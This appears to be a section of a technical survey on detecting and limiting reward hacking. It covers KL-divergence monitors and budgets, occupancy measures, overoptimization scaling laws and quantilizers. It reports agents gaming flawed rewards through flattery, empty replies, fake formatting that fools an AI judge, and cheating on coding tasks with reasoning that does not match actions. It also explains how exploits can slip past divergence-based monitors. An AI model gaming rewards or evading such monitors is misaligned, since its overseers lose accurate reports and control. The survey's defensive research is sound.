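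This led Pan and colleagues to build Polynomaly, a benchmark for detecting such policies. Four of its five tasks involve traffic, and in the fifth the agent sets social-distancing rules in a simulated epidemic. For each task, the team trained policies of different sizes on a flawed reward. One researcher labelled each policy acceptable or problematic by comparing its true reward with that of the others, and the team left out ambiguous policies.

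The trusted policy was a small or medium-sized network, not a person or an imitation of one. It was chosen because smaller networks did reasonably well without hacking. For the task with the stopped cars, it had a single hidden layer of four units.

The detectors compared each policy's action probabilities with the trusted policy's in the same situations, then took the mean or the range of the distances. This gives one score per policy after 5 or 32 complete runs, so the benchmark is closer to a check before release than to a runtime alarm. The last three columns show the AUROC:

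| Task and flaw in the reward | Acceptable / problematic policies | Mean Jensen-Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging: goals weighted wrongly | 3 / 7 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging: speed measured only near the merge | 7 / 9 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging: speed in place of commute time | 16 / 7 | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck: goals weighted wrongly | 3 / 9 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
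| Epidemic: political cost left out | 7 / 6 | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector fell below 60% on at least one task. The best figures also rest on very few policies. Three acceptable policies and nine problematic ones give only 27 pairs to rank, so 88.9% means that the detector ranked 24 pairs correctly. On the epidemic task, the mean Jensen-Shannon distance ranked 19 of 42 pairs correctly, while the range of the Hellinger distance ranked 37 correctly. An engineer without the labels could not have known which summary to use.

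A policy can be labeled "problematic" without being dangerous. In the epidemic simulator, larger networks imposed restrictions before there were clear signs of infection, and kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as misaligned because the public might not accept such early restrictions. A detector that flags this policy detects a departure from what the designers wanted, even though the policy doesn't threaten health.

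### Why the mean can miss a stopped car

A run of the merging task lasts 270 steps, and the detector measures the distance every ten steps, so it takes 27 measurements. Suppose the agent brakes on the ramp where the trusted policy would have kept going, and the distance is 0.6 at two measurements. The car then stands still beside fast traffic. The trusted policy might well wait there too, so suppose the distance is only 0.02 at the other 25 measurements. The mean over the run is then about 0.06.

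A harmless policy that accelerates slightly harder than the trusted one throughout might have a distance of 0.07 at every measurement. Its mean distance would be higher than the stopped car's, but its range would be zero, compared with 0.58 for the stopped car.

The numbers in the example are invented, but the example probably explains why the range did better than the mean on the task where the cars stopped (71.4% against 52.7%). The mean did better on the other traffic tasks.

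Both summaries share a weakness, because the detector looks up what the trusted policy would do in a situation the agent has already created. Continuing to stand still may look reasonable at every step, even though the trusted policy would never have spent 250 steps on the ramp.

### Small changes in action, large changes in situation

*Preventing Reward Hacking with Occupancy Measure Regularization* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a car on a road beside a cliff. Slightly raising the chance of one sharp turn hardly changes the car's action probabilities, but it can send the car off the cliff.

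Suppose the trusted policy has a one-in-a-million chance of making the fatal turn at each step, and the agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance. The KL divergence between their actions is only 0.006 nats per step. But over 1,000 steps, the agent has a 63% chance of going over the edge, compared with 0.1% for the trusted policy. If the episode continues after a crash, the agent spends an average of 37% of its time at the bottom, compared with 0.05% for the trusted policy. Comparing occupancy measures would make the difference obvious, as with the street past the school.

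There is also a mathematical reason to compare occupancy measures. A policy's average reward $J$ is the reward for each pair of situation $s$ and action $a$, weighted by how often that pair occurs. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, it follows that

$$|J(\text{agent})-J(\text{trusted})|\le\sum_{s,a}\left|\mu_{\text{agent}}(s,a)-\mu_{\text{trusted}}(s,a)\right|$$

where $\mu$ is the occupancy measure. This holds for every such reward, including a true reward that nobody has managed to write down. So if the agent spends its time in much the same way as the trusted policy, it can't be doing much worse. The reverse doesn't follow, since an agent that spends its time very differently might be doing better. For actions, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that there are environments where an arbitrarily small divergence costs nearly all the reward.

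In practice, they estimate the divergence by training a second network to distinguish the agent's situations and actions from the trusted policy's. For each pair of situation and action, the network's output approximates the logarithm of the ratio between the pair's frequency under the agent and its frequency under the trusted policy. The average of this output over the agent's behaviour approximates the KL divergence between the two occupancy measures.

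They tested this in versions of Pan and colleagues' traffic-merging, epidemic and blood-glucose simulators, and in a small grid where a robot waters tomatoes. The robot can stand at a sprinkler that makes every tomato look watered. Some of the trusted policies were closer to human demonstrations than Polynomaly's. The traffic policy imitated a standard model of human driving, and the epidemic policy imitated a mixture of hand-written strategies and strategies that governments had used.

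Laidlaw and colleagues divided each training run into ten segments. They counted the agent as hacking if it had a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward than the trusted policy. The AUROC for detecting this was:

| Environment | KL divergence between occupancy measures | KL divergence between actions |
|---|---|---|
| Tomato grid | 100% | 89% |
| Traffic | 100% | 98% |
| Blood glucose | 99% | 79% |
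| Epidemic | 94% | 82% |

Occupancy was better in all four, by between 2 and 20 percentage points. Even the figures for actions are far better than Polynomaly's, but this may be partly because the test was easier. Many of the runs included a penalty for departing from the trusted policy, and outside the tomato grid the agents started training as copies of it. Agents with a strong penalty, or early in training, were therefore close to the trusted policy and unlikely to be hacking. A monitor applied to an unfamiliar agent, which may differ from the trusted policy for good reasons, wouldn't have this advantage.

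Estimating the occupancy divergence took 3,000 to 100,000 steps of the agent's behaviour in each round of training. Once trained, the second network can score single steps, so a monitor could in principle add up its scores during a run, but each new agent would require retraining the network.

Whether an agent is hacking also depends on whose goals define the true reward. In Pan and colleagues' glucose simulator, the proxy was the patient's health risk and the true reward was the cost of treatment, from the point of view of a patient who can't afford much insulin. Laidlaw and colleagues swapped the two. The same generous dosing could count as hacking in the first study and as good treatment in the second, even though its distance from a given trusted policy would be the same.

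### Using the distance as a penalty

Laidlaw and colleagues also used both kinds of divergence as training penalties. On the glucose task, an agent trained without a penalty had a true reward of −599 thousand (higher is better), compared with −73 thousand for the trusted policy. The agent trained with the best penalty on action divergence only matched the trusted policy, while the agent trained with the best penalty on occupancy divergence reached −49 thousand.

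Finding the best strength for a penalty requires the true reward, which designers normally can't measure. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore tried picking the strength at which the divergence drops most sharply, which doesn't require the true reward. On the traffic task, the action penalty tuned this way scored −55.1, far worse than the trusted policy's −2.3, while both versions of the occupancy penalty scored about −1.3. On the glucose task, even the better occupancy penalty scored −159, more than twice as bad as the trusted policy.

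*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this work, explains that the penalty's strength should be $\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the proxy and $r$ is its correlation with the true reward, both under the reference policy. At a correlation of 0.5 the strength is 0.87σ, and at 0.9 it is still 0.44σ, so even a good proxy needs a substantial penalty. But the correlation describes only the situations that the reference policy visits, and hacking often happens elsewhere. A high correlation isn't reassuring on its own, since Pan and colleagues found hacking even where the proxy and the true reward were strongly correlated.

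### Perplexity of action sequences

A simpler detector uses only the order of actions. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) describes a model that learns from normal episodes how often each action follows the two before it. The detector flags an episode if its perplexity, the exponential of the average surprise under this model, is more than two standard deviations above the average for normal episodes. On episodes labelled by experts, 77.6% of its alarms were correct, it caught 81.2% of the reward hacking cases, and its AUROC was 79.8%.

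These numbers are hard to reconcile. The experts labelled 21.3% of the 2,156 episodes as hacking. If the detector was tested on a similar mix, its alarms imply a false positive rate of about 6%. A score that recorded only "alarm" or "no alarm" would then have an AUROC of about 87%, and it would be strange for the full score to do worse. A different mix in the test data could explain this. The AUROC of the full six-detector system is also inconsistent, at 80.8% in the tables but 86.3% in a figure caption. Two of the six detectors need the true reward, which a monitor in use would rarely have.

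Three general anomaly detectors that Shihab and colleagues tested on the same data scored between 67% and 71%. The study seems to be weak evidence that unusual sequences of actions are somewhat more common among reward hackers.

A more basic reason for doubt is that the perplexity model does not account for the situation. A car that stays on the ramp repeats one action. If the normal episodes include cars waiting in traffic, this sequence is among the most predictable possible, so its perplexity would be low.

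### KL divergence as a gauge for language models

Developers often train language models using a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. Training usually starts from a model that has learned to imitate answers written by people, so KL divergence from the starting model is also a distance from a model of human behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues show that for plain text, comparing actions and comparing occupancy measures give the same result, because only one sequence of actions can produce a given text. The two results can differ when a model acts in a world where different actions can lead to the same situation.

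The classic measurements are by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements are expensive, so a large "gold" reward model stood in for people, and smaller proxy models learned from its preferences. As training against a proxy went on, the gold score first rose and then fell, which is overoptimization. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score fitted

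$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The proxy score gives no such warning, because it keeps rising after the gold score has started to fall. According to this formula, the whole gain has disappeared by the time the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

Gao and colleagues also tested best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks one. They fit the gain with $d(\alpha-\beta d)$, which falls back to zero at four times the KL divergence where it peaks. They chose this formula using data up to about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the scores up to about 10 nats.

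*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also works for methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. The formula related KL divergence to how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers, with half the error of a quadratic curve.

KL divergence tracks overoptimization well within one training setup but is a poor guide for comparing setups. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning reached a much higher KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same amount of optimization, so 10 nats could mean serious overoptimization with one method and very little with the other.

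The reading also depends on the reward model's training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons between answers. The improvement in the gold score grew roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\,K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence allowed. Once $K$ exceeds roughly $\ln M$, more divergence brings no further gain and risks overoptimization. Ten times as many comparisons would therefore justify only about 2.3 more nats. Anyone using KL divergence as an alarm would need to know how much data went into the reward model before setting a threshold.

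### Exploits that cost little divergence

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) raises a more general objection. KL divergence adds up every change in word probabilities, whatever the change means. A model can therefore learn to exploit a flaw in the reward, for example by adopting a flattering tone, while increasing the total very little.

Suppose the starting model opens 30% of its answers with flattery, and the reward model scores those answers higher. A trained model that always opens with flattery but otherwise writes exactly as before has a KL divergence of only 1.2 nats per answer. Another model that phrases things slightly differently throughout, adding 0.05 nats at each of 300 words, would reach 15 nats without doing anything wrong. Gao and colleagues similarly noted that some changes increase KL divergence without affecting either reward,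 while small, targeted changes can alter behaviour a great deal.

The chi-squared divergence, which Laidlaw and colleagues used in the later version of their work, may help with some exploits. It is the average likelihood ratio minus one, with no logarithm, so it is much more sensitive than KL to actions the reference policy almost never takes. In the amber-light example, making human acceleration a hundred times rarer nearly triples KL(agent, human) but raises the chi-squared divergence from 8.5 to about 900.

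They trained a small language model five times with each penalty and measured how often a GPT-4o-mini judge preferred its answers to the starting model's. With the chi-squared penalty, this win rate was between 52.0% and 54.0% every time. With the KL penalty, the median was nearly as high, at 51.5%, but one run ended in reward hacking and the lowest win rate was 11.9%. The chi-squared penalty would probably do less to prevent flattery, which is common enough in ordinary answers that the likelihood ratio stays small.

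Most of the newer detectors that Wang and colleagues list for language models don't rely on distance between output probabilities. Some look for changes in the model's internal activations. Another gives a language model a group of runs, some of them hacked, and asks it to identify the anomalous ones, which can reveal exploits that it misses when it sees one run at a time. Wang and colleagues argue that the exploits are too varied for a single standard benchmark, which makes it hard to say how much better any of these detectors is than a plain distance measure.

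## Does a limit on KL divergence keep an agent safe?

A developer can cap an agent's departures from a trusted reference policy, rather than only penalise them, by setting a KL budget, which is a maximum KL divergence for a whole run. With any finite budget, the agent never does anything to which the reference policy gives zero probability. But a reference policy trained on human demonstrations gives some probability to many things that people would never do, and a budget big enough to let the agent learn anything useful can also make rare events common.

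### What a budget rules out

KL(agent, human) contains the logarithm of $p(a)/q(a)$, where $p(a)$ and $q(a)$ are the probabilities of action $a$ under the agent and the reference policy. If $q(a)$ is zero and $p(a)$ is not, the divergence is infinite, so even a budget of 1,000 nats rules out every action that has zero probability under the reference policy.

Other measures lack this property. Total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two policies give to any event, so under a limit of 0.05, an agent could do something 5% of the time that the reference policy never does. Cohen and colleagues, in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, also prove that under such a limit, the only actions an agent makes more likely are those that maximise its reward. If the reward is flawed, this is a problem even when the reference policy is perfectly trustworthy.

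For events that are merely rare, let $q$ be the chance of the event in one run under the reference policy and $p$ its chance under the agent. Sorting runs into those with the event and those without it throws away information, which can never increase a KL divergence. So with a budget of $K$ nats for the whole run,

$$p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}\le K$$

Solving for the largest possible $p$ gives:

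| Chance under the reference policy | Highest chance with 1 nat | Highest chance with 10 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 36% | 100% |
| 1 in 22,026 | 14% | 100% |
| 1 in a million | 9.5% | 76% |
| 1 in a billion | 5.9% | 52% |
| Never | 0% | 0% |

The figure of 22,026 is $e^{10}$. With 10 nats, an agent can make certain anything likelier than that, provided its own actions decide whether the event happens. Making an event a thousand times rarer barely helps, because the cost of producing it grows only with the logarithm of its rarity. (A limit on the likelihood ratio itself is much stricter, since it applies to every action and not just on average.)

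A KL limit also applies equally to good and bad unlikely actions. Making AlphaGo's Move 37 certain would add 9.2 nats of divergence, so a limit of 10 nats per game would allow one such move, or one equally unlikely disastrous one. An agent that maximises reward will choose whichever earns more reward.

### Close to the model, far from the person

All this assumes that people can trust the reference policy, which in practice is only a model of people.

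Suppose a person never switches off a certain safety alarm. A model of that person gives switching it off a probability of 0.5%, and the agent copies the model exactly. The agent's divergence from the model is zero, and the person's divergence from the model is only −ln 0.995, or about 0.005 nats, so the model looks very accurate. But the agent's divergence from the person is infinite. This is possible because KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, the rule that if A is near B and B is near C, then A can't be far from C.

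Ordinary imitation learning makes only KL(human, model) small, so it does little to prevent this.

More demonstrations would presumably lower the 0.5% if the alarm comes up often in the data. They help much less in situations nobody has recorded, where the model has to leave some probability for actions people would never take. Cohen and colleagues argue that a careful imitator should be especially reluctant to rule out simple behaviour there, for the same reason people prefer simple explanations.

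### How little a new situation can cost

Their main theorem makes this precise for an idealised imitator based on Solomonoff induction, a mathematical model of ideal prediction. The imitator considers every computer program that could predict a person's actions. A program of $n$ bits starts with a weight of $2^{-n}$, so shorter programs count for more. As demonstrations arrive, weight moves towards the programs that predicted them well.

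Suppose something happens that has never happened before. By the theorem, there is a policy that gets nearly the highest expected reward from then on, with only a limited KL divergence from the imitator over the rest of the agent's life. The limit depends on how many bits a program needs to describe the reward, the new event and the target reward level, plus a small constant.

The proof starts with any program that predicts the person. One can write a second program that makes the same predictions until the new event and then switches to maximising reward. If the switch takes $\Delta$ extra bits of code, the second program starts with at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the first. The demonstrations can't change this ratio, because the two programs have made identical predictions so far. So when the event happens, at least a $2^{-\Delta}$ share of the imitator's belief is that the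 person will now start maximising reward. An agent that does so pays at most

$$\ln 2^{\Delta}=0.69\,\Delta\ \text{nats}$$

The switch adds to the agent's KL divergence only once, however long the agent goes on acting. If the switch took 100 bits, the total would be at most about 69 nats, or about 0.00007 nats per action averaged over a million later actions.

The bound doesn't depend on how much human data the imitator has seen. With more data, the simplest events are no longer new, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets. An agent could also imitate people with no KL divergence until something new happened, then use its whole KL budget.

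How worrying this is depends on several assumptions. The theorem shows that a policy with high reward and low KL divergence exists, but training may not find it. The policy is dangerous only if near-maximal reward is itself bad, as it could be if the surest way to get it were to seize control of the reward signal. Also, no computer can run the idealised imitator exactly, and a real neural network may rule out actions that the idealised imitator would treat as possible. Rudner and colleagues' cloned policies did this away from their training data, though they also ruled out sensible actions.

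### The teacher who stopped talking

Cohen and colleagues checked part of the argument on a language model, Mixtral-8x7B. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral played the student. A second model rated how positive each student reply was, from 0 to 1, and the agent received this rating as its reward. Mixtral was also the reference policy for the teacher.

They first tried a fixed penalty for each token (a word or piece of a word). Once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the reward outweighed the penalty. When they raised the penalty, the agent learned very little. So they designed a network that limited the total KL divergence over each 256-token conversation, and trained agents with limits of 10 and 20 nats.

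With a KL limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to give empty replies. The student then tended to do the same, and the rating model scored an empty reply at a neutral 0.5. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies, and so more rewards, into the conversation. A limit of 10 nats was too low for the teacher to change the spacing or make every reply empty, but it still used almost all of the 10 nats to move towards silence.

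GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts. It rated the untrained base model above the 20-nat agent in 88.7% of comparisons, the base model above the 10-nat agent in 84.7%, and the 10-nat agent above the 20-nat agent in 82.3%.

Most of the agent's KL divergence from Mixtral came from its first few replies. After several silences, Mixtral predicts more silence, so staying silent adds almost no divergence. Similarly, once the car had stopped on the ramp, the trusted policy might also have waited there.

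A per-token average hides this. A total of 20 nats over 256 tokens is less than 0.08 nats per token, which sounds negligible. When Cohen and colleagues doubled the length of the conversation and kept the total budget the same, the average halved. But empty replies stayed about as frequent with a budget of 10 nats and became more frequent with 20, because more of the conversation came after the switch. A runtime monitor that averaged over recent tokens would probably detect nothing wrong by the middle of the conversation. A monitor based on surprise might even rate the silent teacher as more normal than usual, because repeated silence is so predictable.

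Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher would repeatedly say nothing to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" in even one in 22,000 real conversations, though they did not measure this in the training data. If they are right, the 10-nat agent was more than 10 nats away from real people while staying within 10 nats of the model.

The experiment supports the claim that an agent can steer a model of people into simple behaviour that people wouldn't show, with little KL divergence. It doesn't test whether reward-maximising behaviour is generally simple, because silence is simple for other reasons. The experiment also produced only a rude teacher, which is far less serious than a catastrophe.

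### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the KL limit but changing the reference policy. They would use the imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, which asks for help when its models of the person disagree.

This imitator ranks its models by weight and counts a model as plausible if its weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and the models ranked above it. It gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model assigns. In the toy example with easily offended clients, the plausible models gave one restaurant recommendation probabilities ranging from 11% to 44%, so the imitator used 11%. These minimums usually add up to less than 100%, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the person.

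If the true model of the person is in the set, the lowest probability can't be higher than the person's own. Replacing $q$ with something smaller can only increase $\ln(p/q)$, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{agent},\text{pessimistic imitator})\ge \mathrm{KL}(\text{agent},\text{person})$$

An agent that stays within a KL budget measured against the pessimistic imitator therefore also stays within that budget when measured against the person. If the person would never do something, the agent can't do it either. This removes the gap between model and person, but it doesn't solve the rare-event problem, because the bound in the table applies to people too.

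The guarantee holds only if the true model is among the imitator's candidates, which is unrealistic when the demonstrator is human. The developer must also choose $\alpha$ without knowing the true model's initial weight. If that weight is one in a million and the developer wants 99% confidence that the true model always stays in the set, $\alpha$ must be below one in 100 million.

A small $\alpha$ makes the imitator more cautious, so it may ask for help more often. Cohen and colleagues prove that the cubed probability of asking has a finite sum over all time, so requests become rarer. But the bound on this sum is extremely loose. In the toy example, with about half a million equally weighted models and $\alpha=10^{-14}$, the bound is about $2\times10^{50}$, while the imitator asked about 487 times. That result is far more encouraging than the theorem, but the example is very simple.

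Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version for something like a language model. Training several networks and taking the lowest probability that any of them assigns might be a start. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this where catastrophes are possible without a strong argument that the networks cover all the relevant possibilities. Networks trained on similar data could all make the same mistake.

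Too much disagreement is also a problem, because if the models disagree completely, every minimum is zero and no action is allowed, so the agent has to stop and ask. Stopping is fine for a program that can wait, but much harder for a car in traffic. Cohen and colleagues also accept that a strict limit would hold back an agent that could do much better than people. They aim for "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance".

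### When the reward has extreme errors

Even with a perfectly good reference policy, a KL limit can also fail if the reward is occasionally wrong by a huge amount. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) splits the reward into true usefulness and an error. Whether the limit fails depends on how quickly the probability of an error falls as the error gets very large. This probability falls at least exponentially in a light-tailed distribution and more slowly in a heavy-tailed one.

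Suppose that under the reference policy, the chance of a reward above $t$ is $1/t^2$, which is heavy-tailed. The agent raises this chance to $10/t$, which adds about 10 to its average reward whatever $t$ is. If $t$ is 1,000, the chance rises from one in a million to 1%, and the KL divergence is 0.08 nats. If $t$ is 100,000, the chance rises to only one in 10,000, and the divergence falls to about 0.001 nats. By choosing more extreme errors, the agent can gain any amount of average reward with arbitrarily little divergence. In nearly every run, it behaves just like the reference policy and is no more useful.

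This doesn't work with a light tail. If the chance of a reward above $t$ were $e^{-t}$, the same gain would require about 10 nats in both cases. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of true usefulness, and true usefulness has no upper limit, then gradually relaxing the KL penalty makes the best policy arbitrarily useful.

Kwa and colleagues then tested two open reward models. On text written by a language model, the larger one's rewards looked roughly normal, which suggests light tails. They also searched for token sequences with very high rewards. If an agent produced the highest-reward sequence 1% of the time, its KL divergence would be over 13 nats, and its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. So this failure doesn't look like an immediate problem for reward models of that kind. But they doubt that errors are independent of usefulness, and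 they warn that future rewards could have heavier tails.

Setting a fixed maximum on the reward prevents the problem, but it wouldn't have helped in the silent teacher example, where the reward never exceeded 1 per reply. Comparing occupancy measures instead of actions doesn't prevent the problem, because the same argument applies.

Limiting a divergence other than KL may help. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that a limit on Rényi divergence, which gives more weight to very large likelihood ratios, keeps the reward bounded for some heavy-tailed distributions. This is consistent with Laidlaw and colleagues' better results with a chi-squared penalty, because one version of Rényi divergence is the logarithm of one plus the chi-squared divergence. The proof doesn't cover tails as heavy as $1/t^2$.

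### KL penalties in language-model training

Developers who use KL divergence to train language models usually charge a price for it instead of setting a budget. Wang and colleagues give the standard objective, which is to maximise

$$\text{average reward}-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\text{agent},\text{reference})$$

where $\beta$ is the price of each nat. The agent can depart as far as it likes if the reward is worth it.

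Still, a penalty on divergence also limits it when the reward has a maximum. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse training in which an automatic checker gives 1 for an answer it accepts and 0 otherwise. If idealised training starts from the reference policy, the divergence cannot exceed the rise in the acceptance rate divided by the penalty coefficient $\beta$. With $\beta=0.02$ and a rise from 2% to 100%, the limit is 49 nats. By the rare-event bound, a divergence of 49 nats is enough to make an event certain if its probability under the reference policy is above about 1 in $2\times10^{21}$.

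Moya and colleagues also show that the chance of a wrong but accepted answer can differ from its level under the reference policy by at most $\sqrt{K/2}$, where $K$ is the divergence. At 0.02 nats, this limit is 10 percentage points, but from 2 nats upwards the formula allows any change. The limit applies to both increases and decreases. If the reference policy gets wrong answers past the checker 30% of the time, an agent that stays close to it will do so at a similar rate.

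No penalty of this kind can guarantee fewer wrong answers without losing correct ones, because the calculation contains no information about which accepted answers are correct. An alarm based on the same divergence also lacks that information. Moya and colleagues get it from audits, in which someone checks whether a sample of accepted answers is correct.

In practice, KL penalties sometimes help a lot. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) compares small Qwen 2.5 models trained with no penalty, a KL penalty and the paper's own penalty. The maths rows below show the share of test problems each model solved, and the last row shows how often an AI judge preferred the model's answers to reference answers.

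| Task and source of the reward | Model size (parameters) | No penalty | KL penalty | Their penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, written rules | 0.5 billion | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Maths, written rules | 1.5 billion | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Maths, AI judge | 0.5 billion | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Maths, AI judge | 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| General instructions, learned reward model | 3 billion | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |

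The 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 37.5% of the maths problems before this training. It lost almost all of that ability when trained against an AI judge with no penalty, but improved a lot when a KL penalty was added. Ackermann and colleagues found that the smaller model fooled the judge with answers full of unnecessary brackets and invented formatting tags. When written rules checked the answers, there was much less to exploit, and the KL penalty either made little difference or held the model back. This probably explains why, as they report, the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo dropped the penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards. The developers of Kimi kept it for stability.

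Ackermann and colleagues' penalty, which doesn't use a reference policy, did better than KL in every row of their results table. It discourages training from settling where a small change to the model would sharply change the reward, because they expect exploits to sit on narrow peaks in the reward. In one run, the size of the reward's gradient rose as the model began to fool the judge, so a rising gradient could also serve as a warning sign. They caution that the gradient could be misleading if a wrong answer earned a high reward across a broad region.

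KL penalties can also limit emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work in which a KL penalty suppressed the effect, but a little further training without the penalty was enough for the misbehaviour to spread. In the paper's own experiments, the penalty made it significantly harder for models to learn harmless tasks unlike anything they already did.

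A KL penalty may even make bad behaviour harder to see. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, reported in June 2026 that models trained with the penalty still learned to cheat on coding tasks, but their written reasoning matched their actions less often than that of models trained without it. The researchers don't know whether the leading AI companies use such penalties in production.

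## Can the allowed departure be set from data on safe behaviour?

A KL budget used as a safety limit lets an agent make rare events common, and the method gives no guidance on how many nats to allow. A cap on the likelihood ratio largely solves the first problem. For the second, developers can run a policy that is already safe enough, record what goes wrong and calculate how far a new policy could be allowed to depart from it. This works fairly well when the safe policy is a computer model with known probabilities, but it can go badly wrong when it is a person.

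### Capping the ratio instead of its average logarithm

A KL budget limits only the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio, whereas a cap limits the ratio for every outcome. If no complete run is more than 10 times as likely under the agent as under the reference policy, an event with a one-in-a-million chance under the reference policy has at most a one-in-100,000 chance under the agent. This bound also applies to omissions, such as failing to brake for a pedestrian, because they are events too.

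An agent that respects this cap has a KL divergence of at most ln 10, or 2.3 nats. But an agent limited only by a KL budget of 2.3 nats could exceed the cap, raising the chance of the same event to about 20%.

The cap has to apply to whole runs. Capping each action separately is much weaker because the ratios multiply. With a cap of 1.01 on each of 1,000 actions, the ratio for the whole run can still reach about 21,000.

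A cap on departure from human behaviour restricts good actions as much as bad ones. AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play Move 37. If it had been limited to playing a move at most 10 times as often as humans would, it could have played Move 37 in at most one of every 1,000 such positions.

### Picking from the best human behaviour

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, an agent with a built-in cap. In MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the agent ranks the actions in some distribution by expected reward and picks at random from the top fraction $q$. The distribution might weight actions by how likely a person is to take them.

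Within the top fraction, the quantilizer keeps people's relative frequencies and divides each probability by $q$, so no action becomes more than $1/q$ times likelier. Suppose each action $a$ also has a cost $c(a)$ that the reward leaves out, and people's average cost is $k$. If $D(a)$ is the probability that a person takes the action and $Q(a)$ the probability that the quantilizer does, then

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\le\sum_a\frac{D(a)}{q}\,c(a)=\frac{k}{q}$$

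A quantilizer that picks from the top 10% therefore causes, on average, at most 10 times as much harm as people do, and one that picks from the top 1% causes at most 100 times as much. These limits hold even if nobody knows how harmful each action is.

Best-of-n sampling, described earlier, is an approximate version that doesn't even need people's probabilities. It makes no action more than $n$ times likelier.

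Quantilizers also limit the damage from rewards with extreme errors. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, the chance of a reward above $t$ was $1/t^2$, and an agent with a KL limit could raise that chance to $10/t$. A quantilizer with $q=0.1$ can raise it only to $10/t^2$, so the gain from seeking extreme errors shrinks towards zero as the errors grow.

But the bound limits danger only relative to how often people themselves act dangerously. Suppose 1% of human drives are dangerously fast, and the reward is for arriving early. A quantilizer that picks from the fastest half of drives will speed dangerously 2% of the time. If it picks from the fastest 10%, this rises to 10%, and at the fastest 1% it reaches 100%, all within the bound. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that adjusting this kind of setting can seem to improve performance while the risk grows, until a failure that may be sudden. It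 also raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) analyses a version without human data. A robot explores every situation, then picks one at random from those with a high observed reward and stays there. This works well if faulty rewards affect only a small share of situations. As with the fast drives, though, the result depends on how many of the high-scoring options are bad.

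Repeated decisions cause another problem, because choosing from the top 10% ten times can make a particular sequence of decisions 10 billion times more likely. MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers do poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizers to repeated decisions and gives an efficient algorithm, but it assumes that the hidden costs are independent.

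In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) built quantilizers from recordings of people controlling three simulations: a car in a valley, a one-legged hopper and a pinball table. Each simulation had a flawed reward. The hopper, for example, was rewarded for leaning forward, and an agent trained to maximise that reward leaned forward and fell over. Carey ranked the human runs by the flawed reward and trained networks to imitate only the highest-scoring ones.

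The quantilizers scored higher than the reward-maximising agents on the true measure of performance in all three simulations. Compared with plain imitation of all the runs, the quantilizer trained on the top 1% of hopper runs did substantially better, but the quantilizers in the other two simulations did somewhat worse. A shortage of examples may partly explain the worse results, since the top 1% of 380 pinball games is only about four games.

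Carey also shows that the guarantee depends on which way the reward is wrong. People's behaviour may include large benefits that the reward leaves out. These can offset hidden harms in the average, and a quantilizer may drop the benefits while keeping the harms. For example, a quantilizer that ranks drives by speed would leave out those where the driver stopped to help at an accident. If hidden benefits and harms can both be arbitrarily large, only plain imitation has any guarantee.

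### Calibrating the cap on recorded violations

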